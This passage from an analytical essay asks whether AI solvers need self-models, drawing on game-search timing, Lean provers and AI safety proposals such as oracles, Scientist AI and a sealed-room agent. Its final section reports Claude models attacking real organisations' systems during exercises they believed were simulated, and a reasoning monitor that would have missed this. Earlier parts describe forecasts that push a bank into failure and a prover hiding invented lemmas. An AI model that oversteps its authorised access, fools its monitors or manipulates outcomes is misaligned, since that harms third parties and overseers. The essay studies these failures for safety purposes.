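- The score depends only on the output, whatever time, heat or electricity the solver used.

Proving a theorem with no deadline normally meets all three conditions. Playing chess against an opponent who owns a copy of the program does not, because the opponent can look for a winning game beforehand and, if the program always plays the same move in a given position, repeat that game every time.

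In a closed domain the dualistic model of the task is correct. The argument follows from the definitions, and it is not a published theorem. Let $\pi$ be the solver's policy, $h_i$ the history before step $i$, and $\mu$ the rule by which the task responds to outputs. The true probability of a history is then

$$P(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,\mu(e_i \mid h_i a_i)$$

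The factor $\pi$ stays the same because no earlier output can have damaged the solver. The factor $\mu$ is the same for every policy because the task responds only to outputs. The score depends only on the actions and percepts on the left, so the formula determines every policy's expected score. A dualistic solver already uses this formula. An otherwise equal agent with an accurate self-model calculates the same expected scores and makes the same choice, so the dualistic solver loses no capability by not modelling itself.

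The argument assumes that the solver can carry out the policy it rates highest. A chess player who sacrifices a knight and then cannot find the follow-up fails this condition. Suppose a program wins 40 per cent of its games from a sharp line that perfect play would always win, and 70 per cent from a quiet one. If it assumes it will play perfectly afterwards, it chooses the sharp line and wins 30 fewer games in every hundred. Programs that train by playing against themselves mostly avoid this mistake, because they rate a position by how their own games from it ended. A prover that submits a single finished proof cannot make the mistake, because it has no later moves to misjudge.

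### A clock

Most contests have a time limit, so a solver's score depends on how long it takes as well as on its answers. Suppose a solver may submit one answer per problem and has two methods. Method A takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Method B takes 60 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The solver knows these success rates but not how long the methods take, so it always picks B.

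| Time limit | Solved out of 100, picking B blindly | Solved out of 100, knowing the running times | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 minutes | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The solver always fails with a 30-minute limit. Giving it a table of two running times fixes this, because it only has to rule out the methods that take too long.

A solver without the table could learn from its failures instead. If it gives its estimate of 90 per cent the weight of ten trials, nine timeouts in a row lower the estimate to 9/19, or 47 per cent, and it switches to A. The delay loses four or five problems on average. The solver has also wrongly concluded that B is bad, when B is only slow, so it will keep using A even if the limit rises to 90 minutes.

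A running time is one of the solver's limits, so the table of running times counts as a self-model, though a very thin one. It leaves out what produces the running times, so on a machine twice as fast every entry is wrong until the solver times itself again. The solver might store the table as facts about outside tools, which a dualistic agent can also hold. The solver's model would still leave out the process that reads the table and picks a method, but this matters little if picking takes a second out of 30 minutes.

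### What good timing is worth in games

Programmers have measured how much stronger a game-playing program becomes when it manages its thinking time well. Most of the experiments use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many games from the current position, concentrates on the moves that do well, and finally plays the move it has tried most often. The program can stop at any moment and still have a move ready.

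Huang, Coulom and Lin, in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*, gave their program Erica 40 seconds for a whole game against an older program, GNU Go. Their simplest rule sets the time for each move by dividing the remaining time by a constant. With a constant of 20, Erica won 13.4 per cent of its games. With 80 it won 43.2 per cent, although it used less time, 27 seconds on average against 36. Dividing by 20 spends two seconds on the first move and leaves about three seconds for all the moves after the fiftieth. Thinking longer in the middle of the game, when the search was undecided, and when Erica was losing raised the win rate to 60 per cent. Letting Erica also think during its opponent's turns raised it to as much as 67.4 per cent, though this probably overstates the benefit because GNU Go was the slower player.

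These rules rely on how Go games unfold and how the current search is going, and Erica's speed does not enter into them. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested a rule that does use the program's speed. Their program Orego measures how many simulations it runs per second and works out how many it can still run in the time planned for the move. It stops early if the second most-tried move is unlikely to catch up:

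$$n \cdot \frac{t_{\text{left}}}{t_{\text{spent}}} \cdot p < v_1 - v_2$$

Here $n$ is the number of simulations so far, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the numbers of tries for the two leading moves, and $p$ is the share of the remaining simulations expected to go to the runner-up. Say Orego has run 1,110 simulations in 0.6 seconds and has 0.4 seconds left, enough for 740 more. The leading move has 600 tries and the runner-up 250, a gap of 350. If all 740 went to the runner-up, it could still overtake the leader, so with $p = 1$ the search continues. With $p = 0.4$, the value that worked best, the runner-up is expected to get only 296 more tries, fewer than the 350 it needs, so Orego stops.

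Orego had 30 seconds per game on a 13×13 board, and Baier and Winands ran thousands of games against GNU Go for each rule.

| How Orego shares out its time | Games won |
|---|---|
| Same time for every move | 27.6% |
| Remaining time divided by expected remaining moves | 25.5% |
| The same, multiplied by 2.5, so that early moves get more | 32.0% |
| Stops when the leading move cannot lose its lead | 25.3% |
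| The same, and plans longer searches to use the time saved | 36.7% |
| Stops when the leading move will probably keep its lead, and plans longer searches | 39.1% |

Orego needed 49 seconds per game with the same time for every move to play as well as it did in 30 seconds with the best rule, which is 63 per cent more time. Only part of this gain comes from self-knowledge, since spending more time early in the game reached 32.0 per cent without any measurement of speed. That leaves about seven points for the stopping rule. Measuring speed did not help until the program also planned to use the time it saved, as the fourth row shows. The best rule is a small self-model that forecasts Orego's speed and whether further thought would change its choice.

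The same rule helped in other games. Against a version that only counted expected moves, it won 65 per cent of games in Connect-4, 58 per cent in Breakthrough and 55 per cent in Othello. On the full-size Go board it won about 60 per cent of games against Erica's rules, even with 15 minutes per game.

Poor timing probably weakens a program less as it searches more deeply. The gap between Orego's best rule and equal time per move is about 90 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a chess program at 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. If equal percentage increases within that range add equal numbers of points, 63 per cent more time would be worth about 29 points at this depth.

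Running out of time, however, loses the game outright. The chess program needs just under five seconds for its deepest search on a consumer graphics card, or around 200 seconds for 40 moves, so it would lose a three-minute game on time if it always searched that deeply. Working engines therefore manage their own time, and their testers also measure their speed. For a tournament between two versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero, *Chessformer* (2026) measured the engine's speed on each graphics card, about 20,000 simulations per second on average, and set the clock to match.

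### Where provers spend their computing power

Automated provers usually have no clock, but they do have a budget, so they must decide how long to pursue an approach before trying another. Most of the strongest ones write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a controller that bases this decision on the prover's own failed attempts. Like Orego's stopping rule, it uses how the work is going to determine when to give up. On a set of university competition problems, the controller solved about as many as a fixed number of steps did, at 25.8 per cent lower cost.

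Choosing which problems to attempt can cost far more. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. That price excludes the 344 failures, and the researchers say that finding the tractable problems was also a significant expense. At an assumed $300 per problem, the entire run would cost about $106,000, of which $2,700 would go to the problems the system solved. A prover that could predict exactly which problems it would solve could save the rest. The contract experiments showed that language-model agents are poor at such forecasts, and a forecast here would also require knowing how hard the problems are.

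Feedback from Lean can replace some of this self-knowledge. Ammanamanchi, in *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, gave a language model 100 tasks. The model solved none with one attempt at each and three with eight separate attempts at each. When it could read Lean's error messages and revise, it solved between five and eight. The model did not need to know which kinds of mistake it tends to make, because Lean's error messages showed the ones it had made.

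### Specialised provers and general models

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known system built only for formal proof. It combines a language model with a search for proof steps in Lean, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. The two systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The result therefore belongs to a closed domain, and the score would have been lower under the contest's time limit.

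Later provers have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, which each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Axiom Prover ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved.

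Many of these newer systems are built around general language models, which have improved so much that the specialised part often matters less. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested several designs on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. AlphaProof alone solved none of them. A simple loop, in which the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a proof, read Lean's errors and tried again, solved all nine. The more elaborate system, which adds AlphaProof and a shared pool of ranked attempts, was two to five times cheaper than the loop on two of the harder problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others.

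General models also produced the largest results of autumn 2026. In October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released hundreds of papers from an internal model. Anthropic's Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform for it. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean community certified it within a day, and Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* covered the race to verify it.

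These achievements are poor evidence about what a solver can do without a self-model, because general models probably have one. They have learned from text that describes computers, language models and their weaknesses. An agent that writes notes because it expects to lose track, or divides a job because it is too long for one session, is using facts about its own limits. Nobody reran the Fermat project with a version of Claude that lacked those facts. People also contributed. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end.

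The same results don't show that a self-model is necessary either. Anthropic reports that its agents on the Fermat project at first lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and showed which to prove next. The graph made up for the agents' fading memory without requiring them to understand why they forget, just as a table of running times makes up for not knowing one's own speed.

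AlphaProof is closer to the case in question, since it receives a statement in Lean and returns a proof. Its failure on the nine Erdős problems probably reflects its mathematical ability rather than its lack of a self-model. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried smaller Gemini models in the simple loop, and these solved none of the nine, although they had read about computers. A clean test would give two copies of one prover the same budget, and give only one of them an accurate record of its own speed and past successes.

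### What the proof checker takes over

A prover can be wrong about itself and still have only its correct proofs accepted. Lean passes each finished proof to a kernel, a small program that checks every step against the rules of logic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls acceptance by such a kernel a much stronger guarantee of correctness. The kernel's verdict depends on the proof and the statement, not on the prover's confidence. If an overconfident prover submits faulty proofs, the kernel rejects them and the only loss is computing power.

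Tsoukalas and colleagues saw this protection work when they studied their system's failures. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets a programmer skip a step in a proof and continue. For several problems, the model put this placeholder in the hardest step and remarked that the missing lemma was an established result. The model had invented these lemmas. It was mistaken about what it knew, but the proof did not pass because the gap remained visible. Proofs in ordinary prose lack this protection, so human experts have to check them. OpenAI's release contained three papers without Lean versions that have since been retracted for a sign error.

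The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one that mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this as a statement but would not accept any proof of it. In other cases the statement is true but weaker than advertised. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions alone fill about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the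 26 exceptional cases.

Translation into Lean is still difficult for the models. Ganesh (2026), in *AIProver*, measured how often a system faithfully translated a research-level theorem and its proof in at least one of four attempts. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did so for 41.9 per cent of theorems, and for 79.8 per cent when it could also use Ganesh's specialised prover. To guard against bad translations, Tsoukalas and colleagues made their system first prove that a formal definition gave the right opening terms of a number sequence. In two Erdős problems, their system's proofs exposed an ambiguity in the word "density". A solver with perfect knowledge of its own speed, memory and hardware could still make all of these errors, because they concern mathematics and what people meant by a sentence.

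A Lean proof is also code that a computer has to run. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, before compiling it he put it in a sandbox, an isolated area of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. His computer then ran out of memory, so he finished on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A prover that compiles its attempts on its own computer without a sandbox can exhaust that computer's memory or erase its own files, so it is no longer working in a closed domain.

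## Problem solving in domains that contain the solver

A theorem prover can work in a sandbox because it needs nothing from outside. Most software, engineering and scientific work is harder to isolate. A programmer has to change real computers, an engineer's tools share a power supply with the equipment, and a scientist publishes results that people act on. An AI doing such work can alter the computer it runs on or change the events it is predicting, and it will make mistakes if its world model leaves this out.

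### Software that edits its own machine

Suppose a coding agent has to free 100 gigabytes on a full server. It could delete 40 gigabytes of old logs and 70 of old backups, or a single 120-gigabyte folder that nobody has changed for months. Deleting the folder takes one command instead of two, so the agent deletes the folder, which contains its own neural network. The agent keeps running at first because a copy of the network is still in the computer's working memory, but it cannot run after the next restart.

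An agent with a list of the files it depends on would have deleted the logs and backups. The list is a very thin self-model, like a table of running times. A general rule against deleting files that a running program has loaded would also have worked, and a dualistic agent can follow it. The rule fails when the agent has to decide which programs matter least, because a dualistic agent has no special reason to keep the one that makes its choices.

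Many coding agents are less exposed than this because their language model runs in a distant data centre and only sends commands to the user's computer. A bad command can cut the connection and end the job, but it leaves the model intact.

### Heat and power

A solver's computation affects its surroundings even when it outputs nothing. Suppose a program schedules the machines in a small factory, where a circuit breaker trips if the total load exceeds 100 kilowatts. The program's computer draws 5 kilowatts when idle and 15 when planning. The program measured the background load while it was idle, so it schedules 95 kilowatts of machinery. When a customer changes an order, the program starts planning again, the load reaches 110 kilowatts and the breaker trips.

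If the breaker trips once in every eight-hour shift and stops the factory for two hours, the machines do 570 kilowatt-hours of work per shift. A program that knew its own power use would schedule 85 kilowatts and get 680 kilowatt-hours. The program without a self-model could learn from the stoppages that the breaker trips after order changes, and keep 10 kilowatts spare whenever it expects an order change. But the breaker would trip again when a machine broke and the program had to replan.

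### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a main road would be jammed on 80 per cent of days if nobody published a forecast. Drivers who read a forecast avoid the road, and the higher the forecast, the more of them do so. If the published probability of a jam is $p$, the true probability is

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

If drivers respond to a published jam probability of $p$ so that the road is jammed on a fraction $0.8 - 0.6p$ of days, a forecaster that ignores their response publishes 80 per cent, and the road is then jammed on only 32 per cent of days. The only forecast that comes true is 50 per cent, because $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Researchers call prediction that influences its own outcome performative prediction.

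The forecaster needs a model of what its outputs do, but not of its hardware. AIXI could therefore solve the problem by treating publishing a forecast as an action and the traffic as the result. Even a forecaster that just repeats the last observed frequency would converge on the solution, publishing 80, 32, 61 and 44 per cent in turn and moving closer to 50 each time.

Some cases have no correct forecast. If a road is jammed on 90 per cent of days when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50 per cent, and on 20 per cent of other days, the most accurate forecast is 50 per cent, which is 30 points too high.

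In other cases, more than one forecast would be correct if published, and a forecaster that knows its own influence can then be more dangerous than one that doesn't. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but a published forecast of failure would make customers withdraw their money and raise the chance to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would then both be accurate. A common scoring method penalises a forecast by its squared difference from the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second, so an AI rewarded for accuracy scores better by publishing the forecast that causes the bank to fail. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) describes this incentive to make the world more predictable as a major concern about AIs that only answer questions.

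### Copies of the solver

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by expecting its copy to choose as it does. The same knowledge can also help copies choose differently. Suppose ten laboratories each ask a copy of the same AI which of ten compounds to test. One compound has a 20 per cent chance of working and the others have 15 per cent each. If every copy recommends the best compound, all ten laboratories test the same one, and the chance of finding a drug is 20 per cent. If each laboratory tests a different compound, the chance is about 81 per cent.

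A copy that treats the other laboratories' choices as unrelated to its own sees no reason to avoid the favourite compound. A copy that expects the others to reason as it does can pick its compound using something that differs between laboratories, such as their numbers. Researchers could also solve the problem by assigning the compounds themselves.

An agent can also learn about itself from similar systems, as people learn from others' injuries what could happen to them. Bensinger writes in *The Problem with AIXI* that even two physically identical AIXI-type agents could not draw direct conclusions about themselves from each other.

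### Designing a better AI

An AI that designs another AI can remain in a closed domain if it only writes a proposal that people judge on its merits. The domain opens when people replace the designer with the new AI, because the output then changes the solver's own program.

A dualistic agent can do much of this work by studying agents of its own kind. The chess program described earlier would decline a faster processor for itself, but if asked which processor would suit another copy, it could use the records to recommend the fast one. People who want to improve the program can act on that advice.

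Bensinger similarly writes that if an AIXI that could never break down were building ordinary AIs to act in the world, it would soon learn not to build dualistic ones.

### An oracle with no "me"

Several researchers have proposed keeping a powerful AI's view of itself, or of the world, narrow. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes presented as preliminary brainstorming, proposes a system that learns to predict missing parts of a huge body of data, such as the whole internet. The system's world model can include news reports about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but nothing in the model identifies that project as the system itself.

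To find a cancer treatment, people would ask the system for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. They would read the answer and test the treatment themselves. Byrnes expects such a system to be safe because it would not know that it exists or that it could affect the world, and so could not plan to protect itself or manipulate anyone.

He accepts two drawbacks. The system could not learn by reinforcement, which he thinks requires a representation of one's own actions, and it would need people to carry out its ideas.

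The second question raises a further problem, because once the cancer cure is in the newspapers, the most likely way to cure Alzheimer's disease is for the scientists in Mexico to ask their oracle. The system would then have to predict its own answer, which it cannot do by simulating itself because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. Byrnes suggests asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. This avoids the loop but restricts the answers to what people could plausibly find without such help. If no unaided group is likely to find a cure in ten years, the system can offer only far-fetched scenarios.

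In the comments, one critic doubted that anyone knows how to build such a system. A learner predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training may produce a self-model even if the designers don't want one. Byrnes also noted that a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, could leak information about the hardware into the world model.

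Another critic raised the anvil problem, arguing that the boundary between the system and its surroundings exists only in the designers' model. Byrnes replied by distinguishing "Algorithm Land", where a program sorts a list or plays chess, from the real world, where transistors switch on and off. A brilliant chess move is a meaningless pattern of switching in the real world, while a pattern of memory use that happened to send out radio signals would be meaningless in Algorithm Land. A program that plans only in Algorithm Land can still have physical side effects, but he thought any harmful ones would be accidental.

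This reply applies better to a chess program than to an oracle that models the world. It also leaves out selection by people. One commenter pointed out that if many oracle projects compete, those whose answers happen to keep them running will last. The surviving oracles would then tend to give answers that favour their own survival, even without modelling themselves. Byrnes replaced the proposal the same year with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about the direction.

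### Restricting the subject matter

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a proposal called STEM AI in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it never considers anything else. The main purpose is to keep the model from learning about people, since an AI that cannot model people is much less able to deceive them.

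The restriction would rule out forecasts that people react to and most contact with similar systems. It would not stop an engineering solution from overloading the solver's own power supply. It would also make the model much less useful, because the model could not help with medicine that depends on how patients behave, with economics, or with any task that requires understanding what someone wants. Hubinger thought that protein folding and nanotechnology alone might be valuable enough to justify the restriction.

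He worried most that the model could not help make later AIs safe, because that work requires thinking about people. The model would speed up technology, including AI, without a matching gain in safety. He also noted that a model confined to its own subject could still create models without that limit.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some conditions, and has no goals. It has no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

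The 2025 design was deliberately dualistic. Users were advised to leave the AI out of their questions or to specify that it is cut off from the world, for example because someone immediately deletes its answer. For designing experiments, the recommendation was to treat the AI's computations as "external to the hypothetical world", so that the AI would not consider plans that alter its own code.

This gives up accurate answers about events that the answers themselves affect. Such a system would correctly predict an 80 per cent chance of a jam on the main road if nobody sees the forecast. Once its users publish that number, the forecast is wrong by 48 points. The 2025 design addresses the danger by having a second copy of the AI judge whether releasing the first copy's answer would do harm, but it does not correct the error. The design also has to avoid assumptions that contradict the AI's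 data, because these have probability zero and leave the answer undefined, as it was for an agent certain to take the five-dollar bill.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, changed this part of the design. They acknowledge that the predictor is part of the world and let it model the effects of its own published answers. Each published answer is a variable that can be set to any value, and the predictor estimates what would follow. In the road example, it could estimate the probability of a jam separately for published forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent.

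A separate program then chooses which forecast to release, using rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would come true, as with the bank, the rules can favour the safer one. If none would, the program releases one that would be as close to correct as possible. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The safety now comes from how the predictor is trained. Training never rewards it for what happened after people used its answers, so an accidental bank failure that made a forecast look accurate would not reinforce that forecast. The drawback is that the predictor learns more slowly. If it underestimates how strongly drivers react, developers can add the outcome to the data for a later training run, but the current predictor does not adjust.

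The change brings the predictor's published answers into its world model, but the proposal does not cover how the hardware works. The omission may matter in practice. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a supervisor for agents and gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the patch is for the computer that runs the supervisor, a good forecast has to include the patch's effect on the supervisor. Bengio and Richardson's proof covers only a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether several interacting predictors would also be safe.

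### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to make the boundary physical instead of limiting what the agent knows. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

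The agent cares only about the reward in the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it can get. It therefore has no reason to seek power in the outside world, even if it knows a great deal about it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter expect a sufficiently advanced agent to work out that this world exists.

Like Mentee, the agent leaves exploration to a human mentor, but for a whole episode at a time, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues suspect it would do far better. No real computer could run it, because the agent has to consider simulations of the entire world.

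With this design, the agent cannot learn from results that arrive after the door opens. Suppose it can propose one of two drugs. The first would convince the operator 95 per cent of the time but works in 30 per cent of patients, while the second would convince the operator 80 per cent of the time and works in 70 per cent. The agent proposes the first, because its reward depends on convincing the operator. This limitation hardly matters for theorems, since a proof checker in the room can give the reward at once.

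The computer running the agent is in the same room as the operator, so the agent could print advice that leads the operator to change the computer. The agent could therefore need a self-model to avoid harming itself within an episode, even though the room is closed off from the outside world.

### Does a blind spot make an agent safer?

Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that the weakness of dualistic agents limits both their danger and their usefulness. The best of them might avoid destroying themselves, but they would not repeatedly improve themselves until they far exceeded human ability. He concludes that they are not plausible candidates for either a hostile or a friendly superintelligence. An agent that did begin to improve itself would have to remove its dualism before it could get much further.

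A commenter on his posts suggested using the blind spot as a safeguard. A dualistic AI that wants more computing power might find the computer it runs on, fail to recognise it as its own, and destroy itself by reprogramming it.

The AI's tendency to damage itself is an unreliable safeguard, because it might reprogram a hospital's computers before its own. It could also be dangerous without improving itself. Bensinger expects AIXI to seize control of its own reward, which requires a good model of other people but doesn't require a model of itself. And a dualistic agent that can recommend upgrades for a copy of itself can help people build a system that does model itself.

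A narrow view of the world can also be dangerous in itself, because an agent that believes its task is isolated has no reason to be careful about anything outside it.

### When the boundary was not real

Anthropic reported a case of this kind in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. During security exercises, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found four such incidents, made up of seven runs.

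In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because the explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

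The evidence for bias is clearest for Claude Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed individual pieces of what the model had seen to copies of it that lacked the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly behaved the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

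Discounting evidence can have this effect. Suppose a model begins 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees three signs that are each ten times as likely in the real world. It should be only 9 per cent sure after seeing them. If it treats each sign as only one and a half times as likely in the real world, it remains 97 per cent sure.

Recklessness matters as well as bias, because even that model should stop if it cares enough about the harm. If solving the exercise gains 1 point and damaging a real company loses 100, a 3 per cent chance of damage outweighs the gain.

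Like a dualist agent, the models treated a boundary as real when it was not, and so failed to account for some effects of their actions. The anvil falls on the computer that runs the agent, which the agent regards as just another object. The models' actions affected organisations that they described as props in an exercise.

AIXI draws the boundary between itself and everything else, whereas the models drew it between the exercise and the real world. AIXI can represent a world in which the organisations are real and suffer damage, so it would have had no special difficulty here. The models did have some knowledge of themselves, and this may have made the error easier to make. An AI that knows developers test systems like it in simulations has an extra reason to believe that it is in one.

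Unlike AIXI with the anvil, the models could also represent the truth about their situation. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that it was in a copy of the entire internet, and later realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic warns that stopping may have been luck, since the model continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

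Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do in a real network.

A safeguard could also make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. An isolated network would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models believed.
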